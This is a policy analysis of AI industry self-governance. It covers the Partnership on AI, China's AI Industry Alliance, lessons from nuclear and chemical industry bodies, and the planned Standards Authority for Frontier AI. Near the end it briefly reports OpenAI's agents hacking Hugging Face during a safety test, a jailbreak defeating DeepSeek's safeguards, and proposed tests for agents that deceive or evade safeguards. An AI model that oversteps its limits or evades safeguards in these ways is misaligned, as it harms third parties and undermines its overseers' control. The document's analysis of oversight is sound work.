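Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership in about 2019 with some reservations. Its *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* described ethical principles as only a first step that needed to be backed by binding safeguards. Access Now resigned in October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Access Now had found no sign that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership would never agree.

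That conclusion was surely right. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* noted that the ACLU and other members had led or supported campaigns to ban facial recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft were among its best-known sellers. The Partnership had published educational material on the technology without taking a position on whether anyone should use it. More than half of its members were non-profits, but their majority was of little use because the Partnership looks for consensus.

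Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership's programmes were only two years old. She expected results over the next year. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake-detection contest as an example of progress. She also said the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced how companies dealt with the subject internally, but she would not name the companies.

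This was a weak answer, because a company can enter a contest without changing how it treats its own products, and nobody can check an improvement at an unnamed company. The complaint about the ban is less damaging, since Access Now must have known who the other members were when it joined.

Other prominent critics have left too. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but none of them is on the Partnership's 2025 list. They may have left for different reasons, and the ACLU has stayed.

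### The 2023 guidance on releasing models

The Partnership had another chance to influence developers three years later, when it published guidance for companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products (Partnership on AI, 2023). The guidance came out on 24 October 2023, a week before Britain's AI safety summit.

A steering committee on safety had begun the work in 2022. After a workshop with IBM in April 2023, staff developed the text with a working group over the summer. People from more than 40 institutions contributed overall. The Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists the working group's 15 members. Eight came from AI companies, five from research institutes and civil society, and two from the Partnership's staff. The companies outnumbered the other outside members, although they had only half the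 seats on the Partnership's board.

Naming these people was an improvement, because in 2020 the Partnership rarely disclosed who contributed to its policy papers. But the list doesn't show who argued for what, and the Partnership warned readers not to treat the text as any contributor's own view.

To use the guidance, a developer picks one of three types of model and one of four types of release on a website, which generates a list of practices. A company that lets anyone download a music generator gets 10 guidelines, while one that offers a frontier model through a controlled service gets all 22. Most guidelines have "baseline" practices, which are the suggested minimum, and "recommended" ones that go further.

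Some of the baseline practices are quite specific:

- Companies should pay the people who label training data more than the local living wage, or hire contractors who do.
- They should publish a list of a model's "key ingredients", which can include its size, its architecture and the computing power used to train it.
- They should describe how they tested the model, what they found and what the tests missed.

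An auditor could check the wage rule by comparing payroll records with living costs. The rule on ingredients is looser, because "can include" lets the company choose what to disclose. OpenAI refused to disclose the size, architecture or training compute of GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before one of its employees appeared on the working group's list. Under this wording, that refusal would not clearly have broken the rule.

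The guidance is less exact about dangerous capabilities. It calls for internal and external testing and restricted access to frontier models until developers have demonstrated adequate safeguards, but it has no equivalent of the Forum's biosafety threshold. The Partnership covered more kinds of harm, including bias, environmental damage, job losses and human rights abuses, most of which the Forum does not address.

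The guidance's definition of a frontier model has aged well, perhaps better than expected. In 2023 the guidance put GPT-4 and Claude in the middle category and reserved the frontier category for models well beyond the state of the art. But its frontier criteria also include whether a model can execute commands or act directly in the real world, and a model need not meet every criterion. Many ordinary products of 2026 are agents that do this, so their developers could reasonably be expected to follow all 22 guidelines.

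### Who used it?

Executives from Meta, Microsoft and Google praised the guidance when it came out, but none promised that their company would follow it. The OECD lists it in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (*PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*), which helps people find it but doesn't show that anyone uses it.

The Partnership kept working on the text. In July 2024 it published more detailed advice on models that anyone can download. That November it extended its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) to companies that adapt models, host them or build applications with them.

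It had also promised yearly case examples of companies applying the guidance. The Partnership on AI's *Workstream* page for the project lists none by title, and its newest item dates from November 2024. Eighteen supporters of the Partnership's framework on AI-generated media did submit case studies, with Google in the final round. Companies were apparently more willing to discuss how they label synthetic images than how they decide whether a powerful model is safe to release.

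In 2025 the Partnership published three reports on AI agents and gained 13 partners, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It also formed a European committee and a committee for businesses that use AI. In February 2026 it announced a forum with the bank JPMorganChase on how businesses use AI. This work may well help a bank choose and supervise an AI agent, but it puts less pressure on the companies building the most powerful models.

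### An alliance run by a state think tank

China's AI Industry Alliance brings together companies under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a ministry think tank, runs the Alliance's secretariat. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the Alliance's secretary-general, according to the Chinese security site Secrss.

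In December 2024, 17 companies signed the Alliance's AI safety commitments. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. In the text published by the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), each company promised to do six things:

- appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, and manage risks from development to deployment;
- test models before releasing or updating them, using specialists who try to make them misbehave;
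- protect training data from tampering and users' data from unauthorised access;
- secure the software and hardware on which its models run, and prepare for incidents;
- tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it poses;
- research newer dangers, such as loss of control over AI agents and robots, and share the results.

Much of this resembles the promises that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit seven months earlier. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thought the Chinese text drew directly on the Seoul promises, because some of the wording is identical. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI, which had both signed the Alliance's commitments, had joined the Seoul list by February 2025.

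The Alliance's commitments are more detailed than the Seoul promises on data and infrastructure, and they mention open-source models, an area where Chinese developers are strong. But the Seoul promises called for a frontier AI framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, while the Alliance's members promised only to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have seen firm limits as too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy.

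The text does not mention copying other companies' models either. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the three developers that Anthropic accused of distillation in 2026, were among the first signatories.

### The 2025 revision and the companies' disclosures

CAICT and several research institutions released a revised framework in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, adding sections on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation. They issued it through a state-backed network of institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. In the version that 汪 (2025) reproduced for the Chinese technology site IT Home, the network's members launch the commitments, whereas the 2024 text was written in the name of the companies that signed it.

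AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether the network signals a serious national commitment or is mostly talk. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the government backed the network mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the government's immediate priority at home was innovation.

That summer, 18 companies disclosed how they had put the safety commitments into practice, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's newsletter, *China TMT Bi-monthly Update* (2025). The Partnership never got this many developers to report on its 2023 guidance. But the companies were describing their own conduct, so the disclosures show that they were willing to report without establishing that their reports were complete.

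CAICT planned to follow up with more disclosures and with tests, which could be a stronger check than anything at the Forum or the Partnership. But CAICT would then convene the companies, help write their promises and judge whether they had kept them, which would give it some reason to report that its programme was working.

Separately from the commitments, Chinese developers have had to register public chatbots and image generators with the government since 2023, and they had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The process resembles licensing, but it tests for prohibited content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so a company could pass without showing that its model won't help someone make a weapon.

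### What "not lobbying" means when officials run the meetings

A ban on lobbying like the Forum's would make little sense at the Alliance, because it would have to forbid members from talking to the secretariat. The secretariat is CAICT, an arm of the ministry. If an engineer from DeepSeek tells CAICT's staff that a draft testing requirement is impractical, the engineer is taking a company's case to the government, which looks like lobbying, but is also talking to the secretariat as members of any forum do.

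In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge for the industry. Singer found that these became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies in such a group can shape a rule before it exists without contacting a legislator, and officials can find out what companies will accept before making it compulsory.

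Companies are probably under more pressure to sign than the word "voluntary" implies, because a developer that refuses may soon need the same government's approval for a product. American companies faced a milder version of this pressure in 2026, when the White House asked for early access to their models.

Critics of the Forum fear that companies will steer officials, but at the Alliance officials may also steer the companies. The companies' safety promises may then weaken or strengthen as the government's priorities change, and a member that disagreed would find it hard to say so publicly.

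### The three bodies compared

| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI | AI Industry Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Each member company appoints a director | Equal numbers of company and non-profit directors | CAICT runs the secretariat, and each company decides whether to sign the commitments |
| Who pays | Almost entirely the member companies | Companies (53 percent) and philanthropists (47 percent) in 2025 | Presumably the state in part, since CAICT supplies the secretariat |
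| What it publishes | Briefs, technical reports and members' thresholds | Guidance, the names of some contributors and case studies on synthetic media | The commitments and their signatories, with disclosures by 18 companies |
| Who can check | Anyone willing to compare the members' published frameworks | Non-profit partners, who see some of the work from inside | CAICT, through the tests it planned |

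Neither the Partnership nor the Alliance produced stricter guidance than the Forum on the most dangerous capabilities. The Alliance's commitments contain nothing as firm as the Forum's advice to hold back a model that passes a threshold before its safeguards are ready. The Partnership's advice on restricting frontier models comes closer, but it sets no threshold, so it is harder to tell when it applies.

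The Partnership was more specific than the Forum about pay and public disclosure, which its non-profit partners care about. Wider membership seems to have done more to broaden the guidance than to make it stricter. The companies had a strong presence on the working group, so the guidance doesn't fully show what civil society would have written alone.

The Alliance's official ties seem to have helped most with participation. It got nearly all the big Chinese developers to sign its commitments and then got 18 companies to report. But the commitments are easy to keep, because they require testing without setting a result that a model must achieve. DeepSeek promised to test its models for safety, yet CAISI found in 2025 that a common jailbreak got past the safeguards of even its most secure model. DeepSeek could have tested that model thoroughly and still released it without breaking its promise.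 Zhipu made a separate promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but none of the 12 developers that had published one by April 2025 was Chinese.

One clear advantage of the Partnership's design is that its members include people who are free to criticise it. Access Now didn't depend on the member companies or on a ministry, so it could write a public letter saying that the Partnership was not changing companies' behaviour. A director of the Forum who wrote a similar letter would be criticising their own employer.

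## What studies of nuclear and chemical industry bodies found

Nobody has measured how AI developers' forums affect safety, because the forums are too new and disclose too little about their members' conduct. The evidence is better for nuclear power and chemicals, where one company's accident damaged the whole industry's reputation and the companies responded by regulating themselves. American nuclear companies set up an inspection body and left lobbying to other organisations, while the chemical companies ran their safety programme through the same association that lobbied for them.

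### How nuclear companies inspect one another

A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls INPO unique because the companies oversee it but have also given it "ample authority" to press any of them to change.

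INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. Its teams combine permanent staff with people on loan from other utilities, who know from experience what tends to go wrong. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, described the process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

INPO gives each plant a numerical grade and keeps its reports from the public. Claims Journal (2010) reported that chief executives had to attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with badly run plants answered for them in front of the other executives. One of them, Michael Morris of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

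If a company still doesn't improve, INPO can go to its board. Slides published by the think tank CSIS describe pressure that can lead to new leadership or a plant's shutdown. In 1987, for example, the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's president resigned early in 1988.

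A bad grade also costs money. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the ways it holds plants to account. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that INPO has close links to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer through which plant owners insure one another. Federal law gives them a further stake in each other's safety. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to a limit of more than $130 million per reactor.

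The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power to close a plant, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. The NRC also relies on INPO to oversee training programmes for plant staff.

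The public mostly can't see what INPO tells the regulator, the NRC. When a campaign group sued for some of INPO's reports, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold confidential information that a company supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish. Meserole's request to Congress about AI companies' voluntary disclosures concerned much the same problem.

### Who lobbies for nuclear power

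The industry formed the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) in 1994 by merging several older groups. NEI lobbies Congress and argues with the NRC about its rules. Many companies fund both NEI and INPO, much as the Frontier Model Forum's members fund both the Forum and their own lobbyists.

Both nuclear bodies deal with safety, but INPO works mainly with the plants, while NEI comments on draft safety rules and writes technical guidance that the NRC sometimes endorses. A plant manager can therefore admit a mistake to INPO's inspectors without telling the NEI staff who negotiate with Congress.

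The Forum separates safety work from lobbying less completely than the nuclear industry does. In that industry, NEI would normally handle work like the Forum's testimony and its recommendations to federal agencies. INPO's main job is inspecting its members, and the Forum does nothing equivalent.

### Did INPO make the plants safer?

The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the plant owners' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Drawing on well over a hundred interviews, Rees described appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and a dramatic improvement afterwards, in which INPO was a powerful force. He called INPO's approach "communitarian regulation" because it relied on shared professional standards and peer pressure among members.

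Rees did not think peer pressure had worked by itself. He called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which INPO could call on if a company ignored INPO.

The evidence usually cited in INPO's favour is a large improvement in plant performance. US reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. Output mainly measures reliability, but a plant that rarely has to shut down suddenly is probably safer too. No American plant has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since INPO began work.

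It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules after the same accident, so both bodies were pressing the plants at the same time. Output rose about twice as much in INPO's second decade as in its first. This may be because INPO needed time to build its authority, since some members resisted it in the first five years. But operators were also gaining experience, and in the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running.

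Researchers usually separate such causes by comparing members with non-members, but INPO never had a comparison group because all the utilities joined at about the same time. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho cites, used a model instead and found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That finding depends on the model's assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

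Other accounts divide the credit differently. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together for the gains of the previous 20 years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more weight to regulation and to the protesters who had learned enough engineering to identify faults at individual plants.

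INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The damage had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

Rees's interviews are good evidence that INPO changed how companies ran their plants. Nobody has shown convincingly how much of the improvement would have happened under the NRC alone.

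### A safety programme run by a lobby

The chemical industry's turning point was the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people. In the US, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

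The association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. It was still the industry's main lobby when it launched the programme. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices but not the results companies should achieve. One, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

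Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can impose on each other.

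### What King and Lenox measured

Unlike INPO, Responsible Care did not include many of the companies in its industry, so Andrew King and Michael Lenox could compare members with non-members. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their toxic chemical emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. The number of participating companies rose from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996, and these companies owned about a third of the plants.

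King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the smallest spill that companies must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for a highly toxic substance like arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

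Members of Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than similar companies when the programme began. Over the following years, they improved more slowly than non-members, relative to others in their branch. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care had improved its members' performance, but they were cautious about saying that it had done harm.

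The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a company could point to large reductions under Responsible Care even though non-members had done at least as well. King and Lenox also raised the possibility that members had reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were and could explain the result.

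Researchers argued that poor performers could use membership of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's respected safety and environmental programme, as a "smoke screen" that made it harder for outsiders to tell them from careful companies. They also noted that the programme began as a response to a threatened reputation, and that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think instead of reducing pollution. INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, has less opportunity to do this because it leaves public advocacy to NEI, the industry's trade association. This is a good argument for keeping a safety body away from lobbying, but INPO and Responsible Care differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show how much the separation mattered.

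### Later studies and outside certification

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, revisited the question with data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. In an earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they had criticised King and Lenox's method for estimating changes in a plant's output. The method used figures reported by the plants, and a plant might report a 20 percent fall in output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

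They also addressed the more basic problem that companies choose whether to join. If companies with stubborn pollution joined to get help, for example, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. If local politicians force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, for instance, joining Responsible Care costs the company less because it has already done some of the work, but nothing has changed at its plant in Louisiana. If the company joins and the Louisiana plant then becomes cleaner or dirtier than similar plants, the programme is more likely to be the cause.

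They found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would offset nearly four years of decline. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, had found no average effect on pollution per employee in most tests and increases of 7 to 9 percent in a few. The studies found that Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution, but the evidence that it made pollution worse is weaker.

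Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 put the reduction among members at 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants per year, depending on the method. Incentives may explain the difference. An explosion is expensive for the company that causes it, so companies have reason to follow advice on preventing one even if nobody checks, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

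The association replaced its codes in the early 2000s. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its spokesman, Terry Yosie, answered the criticism by citing a modernised management system and a security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme. From 2005, every member needed certification from an outside auditor.

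Two studies found no sign that third-party certification, the obvious remedy, worked. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. A large improvement would probably have shown up, but the studies could have missed a small one.

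One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste, and that its staff follow it, without checking whether the plant's emissions have fallen. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, judge how well a plant is run.

### Which conditions do AI developers meet?

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. The nuclear case suggests that it also needs a regulator who can step in when persuasion fails, and members who all stand to lose if one of them has an accident. The table compares the three industries on these conditions.

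| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | AI developers' forums in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Peers visit every plant | Companies graded themselves | No forum inspects its members, though government institutes test some models by agreement |
| Penalties | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums, complaints to the board | Expulsion in theory | None published by the Frontier Model Forum |
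| A regulator behind the body | The NRC can close a plant | Environmental regulators enforced the law but not the codes | No US licence to lose, but possible fines in California and the EU |
| Shared exposure to an accident | Reputation, a mutual insurer and a legal duty to contribute | Reputation | Reputation |

The closest thing to inspection was the external auditing that AI companies promised in their September accord with President Trump. In *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but objected that it had no effective means of enforcement. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. The chemical studies suggest that what the auditors examine also matters. Auditors who check only whether a company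 has a safety framework may approve the company without learning whether its models are dangerous.

*Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways to govern AI models while they are in use, rated industry self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest of its four scenarios. It judged three techniques to be blocked in that scenario, all of which need a trusted outsider to vouch for the result. It acknowledged that an industry body with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better.

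AI forums also lack the kind of support INPO gets from a regulator that licenses every nuclear plant. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 provide for fines, but neither law gives a forum that support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found researchers fairly optimistic about applying nuclear lessons to domestic AI safety. But the lessons it describes are mostly about government regulation, such as liability rules, incident reporting and making developers prove that risks are below a set limit.

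AI companies come closest to meeting the condition of shared exposure. *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that their chief executives worry a disaster like Chernobyl could turn the public against AI. Chemical companies also feared for their shared reputation after Bhopal, but that fear did not lead members of their industry body to cut pollution faster than non-members. Nuclear plant owners had money at stake in each other's plants as well as a shared reputation.

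*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research, giving each company a financial reason to care about the others' mistakes. Ordinary insurers were instead retreating from AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026).

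Even if a forum met all these conditions, outsiders would struggle to show that it worked. King and Lenox could study chemical companies because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. AI developers publish no comparable figures on dangerous incidents or near misses.

### Can a body like INPO survive a race?

AI companies compete for customers in a way that nuclear utilities did not. In 1979 a typical American utility had a local monopoly and charged prices set by the state, so it could tell another utility about a faulty valve without losing a customer. An AI company's customers can switch to a rival's model in minutes. If a forum's members delay a model to make it safer, a company outside the forum can release its own and take their business. An article in Lawfare argued that competition was producing a "race to the bottom"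 on safety and that the Forum lacked the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight to stop it.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), Bhardwaj sees this competition as a reason for AI companies to copy the nuclear industry. He argues that if one company releases a dangerous model, its rivals may feel they have to follow, so the companies are already hostages of one another. This explains why careful companies might want a common rule, but not how they could get a reckless one to join.

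Aviation is a better comparison because airlines compete hard for passengers. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examined aviation and nuclear power and found that industry groups had been key to improving safety in both. The paper made recommendations to national regulators as well as to bodies like the Forum. Airlines can't escape safety rules by staying out of a voluntary group, since they need a government's permission to fly, whereas developers need no such permission to release a frontier model in the US.

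INPO also kept its members after many of their plants began selling electricity in competitive markets. But utilities face milder competition than AI companies do, because a utility can't take over the electricity market by inventing a better reactor every few months.

INPO now has a problem with non-members too. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

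Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections of power plants, which Nieh justified partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. INPO's members built that culture over decades, and the newcomers may not share it. Insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, so they could still push the newcomers towards INPO.

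## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted an industry body that would test frontier models under government supervision. The nuclear industry has a similar arrangement, in which the industry's inspectors can call on a regulator with the power to close a plant. By late September 2026, the three companies were planning to go ahead without government supervision. They provisionally called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. No launch, chief executive or founding document had become public by early December.

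### What Hassabis proposed

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms. Industry would provide most of the money and the federal government would oversee the work. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board.

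The authority would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that passed certain thresholds would count as frontier, whether American or foreign, open or closed. Its developer would voluntarily share it for up to 30 days before release, and the authority would test it for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. The authority could also check whether AI agents tried to deceive people or get around safeguards. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

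Hassabis expected the developers to help write the first tests. The body would later write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US. He also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

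Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that Hassabis wanted the body running within months and had heard "very positive" signals from the administration. Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were among those who praised the idea.

Amodei wanted a stronger body, a federal agency that could block a model's release from the day it opened. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compared his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration for that reason. The disagreement is partly about how good the tests are. A compulsory test that works badly could hold back safe models and approve dangerous ones, which is a reason to try it out voluntarily first. But the developer most likely to fail can decline to take part in a voluntary trial.

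### How the government dropped out

Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting regularly since July, according to *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. The White House drafted an executive order to create a similar body, but the draft won too little support inside the administration and was effectively abandoned before the end of the summer.

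Opposition from other technology companies seems to have helped stall the plan. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes the stall to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government got further involved. Subscribers soon sued the companies for agreeing with each other.

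Zuckerberg's opposition may also explain why the three companies didn't give the job to the Frontier Model Forum, which they had helped found. Meta appoints one of the Forum's directors, and the Forum depends on agreement among its members.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Amodei's September essay on slowing down. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the plan to proceed without government oversight. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the details below could be incomplete or out of date.

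The working group was discussing possible leaders for the body, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Most of the possible leaders are better known for their government experience than for testing AI models, which makes sense if the founders still hope for official backing.

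### What the new body would do

李 describes four planned functions and a possible fifth. All would take SAFA beyond the Forum's present work, and some would overlap with those of CAISI, the US government's testing institute.

SAFA would support testing by outsiders before a model's release. The Forum has described how such testing can work and recommends it "where appropriate", but doesn't arrange it. SAFA could go further by standardizing the terms. At present, a non-profit that wants to test three companies' models may have to negotiate separately with each over how long it gets, whether it can access a version without safeguards, and what it may publish. A common rule could guarantee every qualified tester, say, three weeks with the model both with and without safeguards. CAISI already tests models before release under its own agreements, so its work would overlap with SAFA's, but it could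 continue as one of several testers.

SAFA would also write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. The Forum's information-sharing agreement lets a company keep a finding to itself, and the Forum has mostly advised governments on how to avoid badly designed reporting duties. SAFA might instead specify which events a company must disclose, to whom and how soon. OpenAI's agents recently hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a safety test. An adequate rule would have to cover accidents like this, in which the company's own model did the damage and no criminal was involved.

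SAFA's incident-reporting function overlaps with the work of government more broadly, not just CAISI. NIST and CAISI have been working on how to manage AI incidents, California requires large developers to report the most serious ones, and in October the Trump administration said that developers must report security incidents. A single form that satisfied everyone would save work. But if SAFA finished its definition of an incident first, officials might adopt it along with any omissions.

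The third function is to spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have made. SAFA could add most to the Forum's guidance here. The Forum's members all have thresholds for biological risk, but each decides for itself what counts as "significant" help to an attacker. SAFA could choose a number and a baseline, for instance a rise of 5 percentage points in a novice's chance of success compared with the tools of 2023. Outsiders could then check whether a company had kept its promise. CAISI measures what models can do but doesn't judge whether companies keep their promises, so its work would overlap little with this function.

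SAFA would also set up a system for certifying independent auditors, which neither the Forum nor CAISI does. The Forum has only listed the qualities it thinks a good assessor should have. Certification is needed because anyone can now claim to be an AI auditor, but the companies would help decide who is fit to audit them.

Until 2002, American accountants had a comparable arrangement, in which their own profession largely oversaw the firms that audited public companies. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress gave the job to a new board supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The research on chemical companies is another warning, because certifying their management systems had no visible effect on pollution or accidents. SAFA would therefore need to specify what auditors examine as well as who they are.

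In September it was still undecided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Forum doesn't test models, but testing is one of CAISI's most important jobs, so this is where SAFA and CAISI would overlap most. Some members of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its work. Hassabis had argued that an industry-funded body could afford excellent researchers and enough computing power for large-scale testing.

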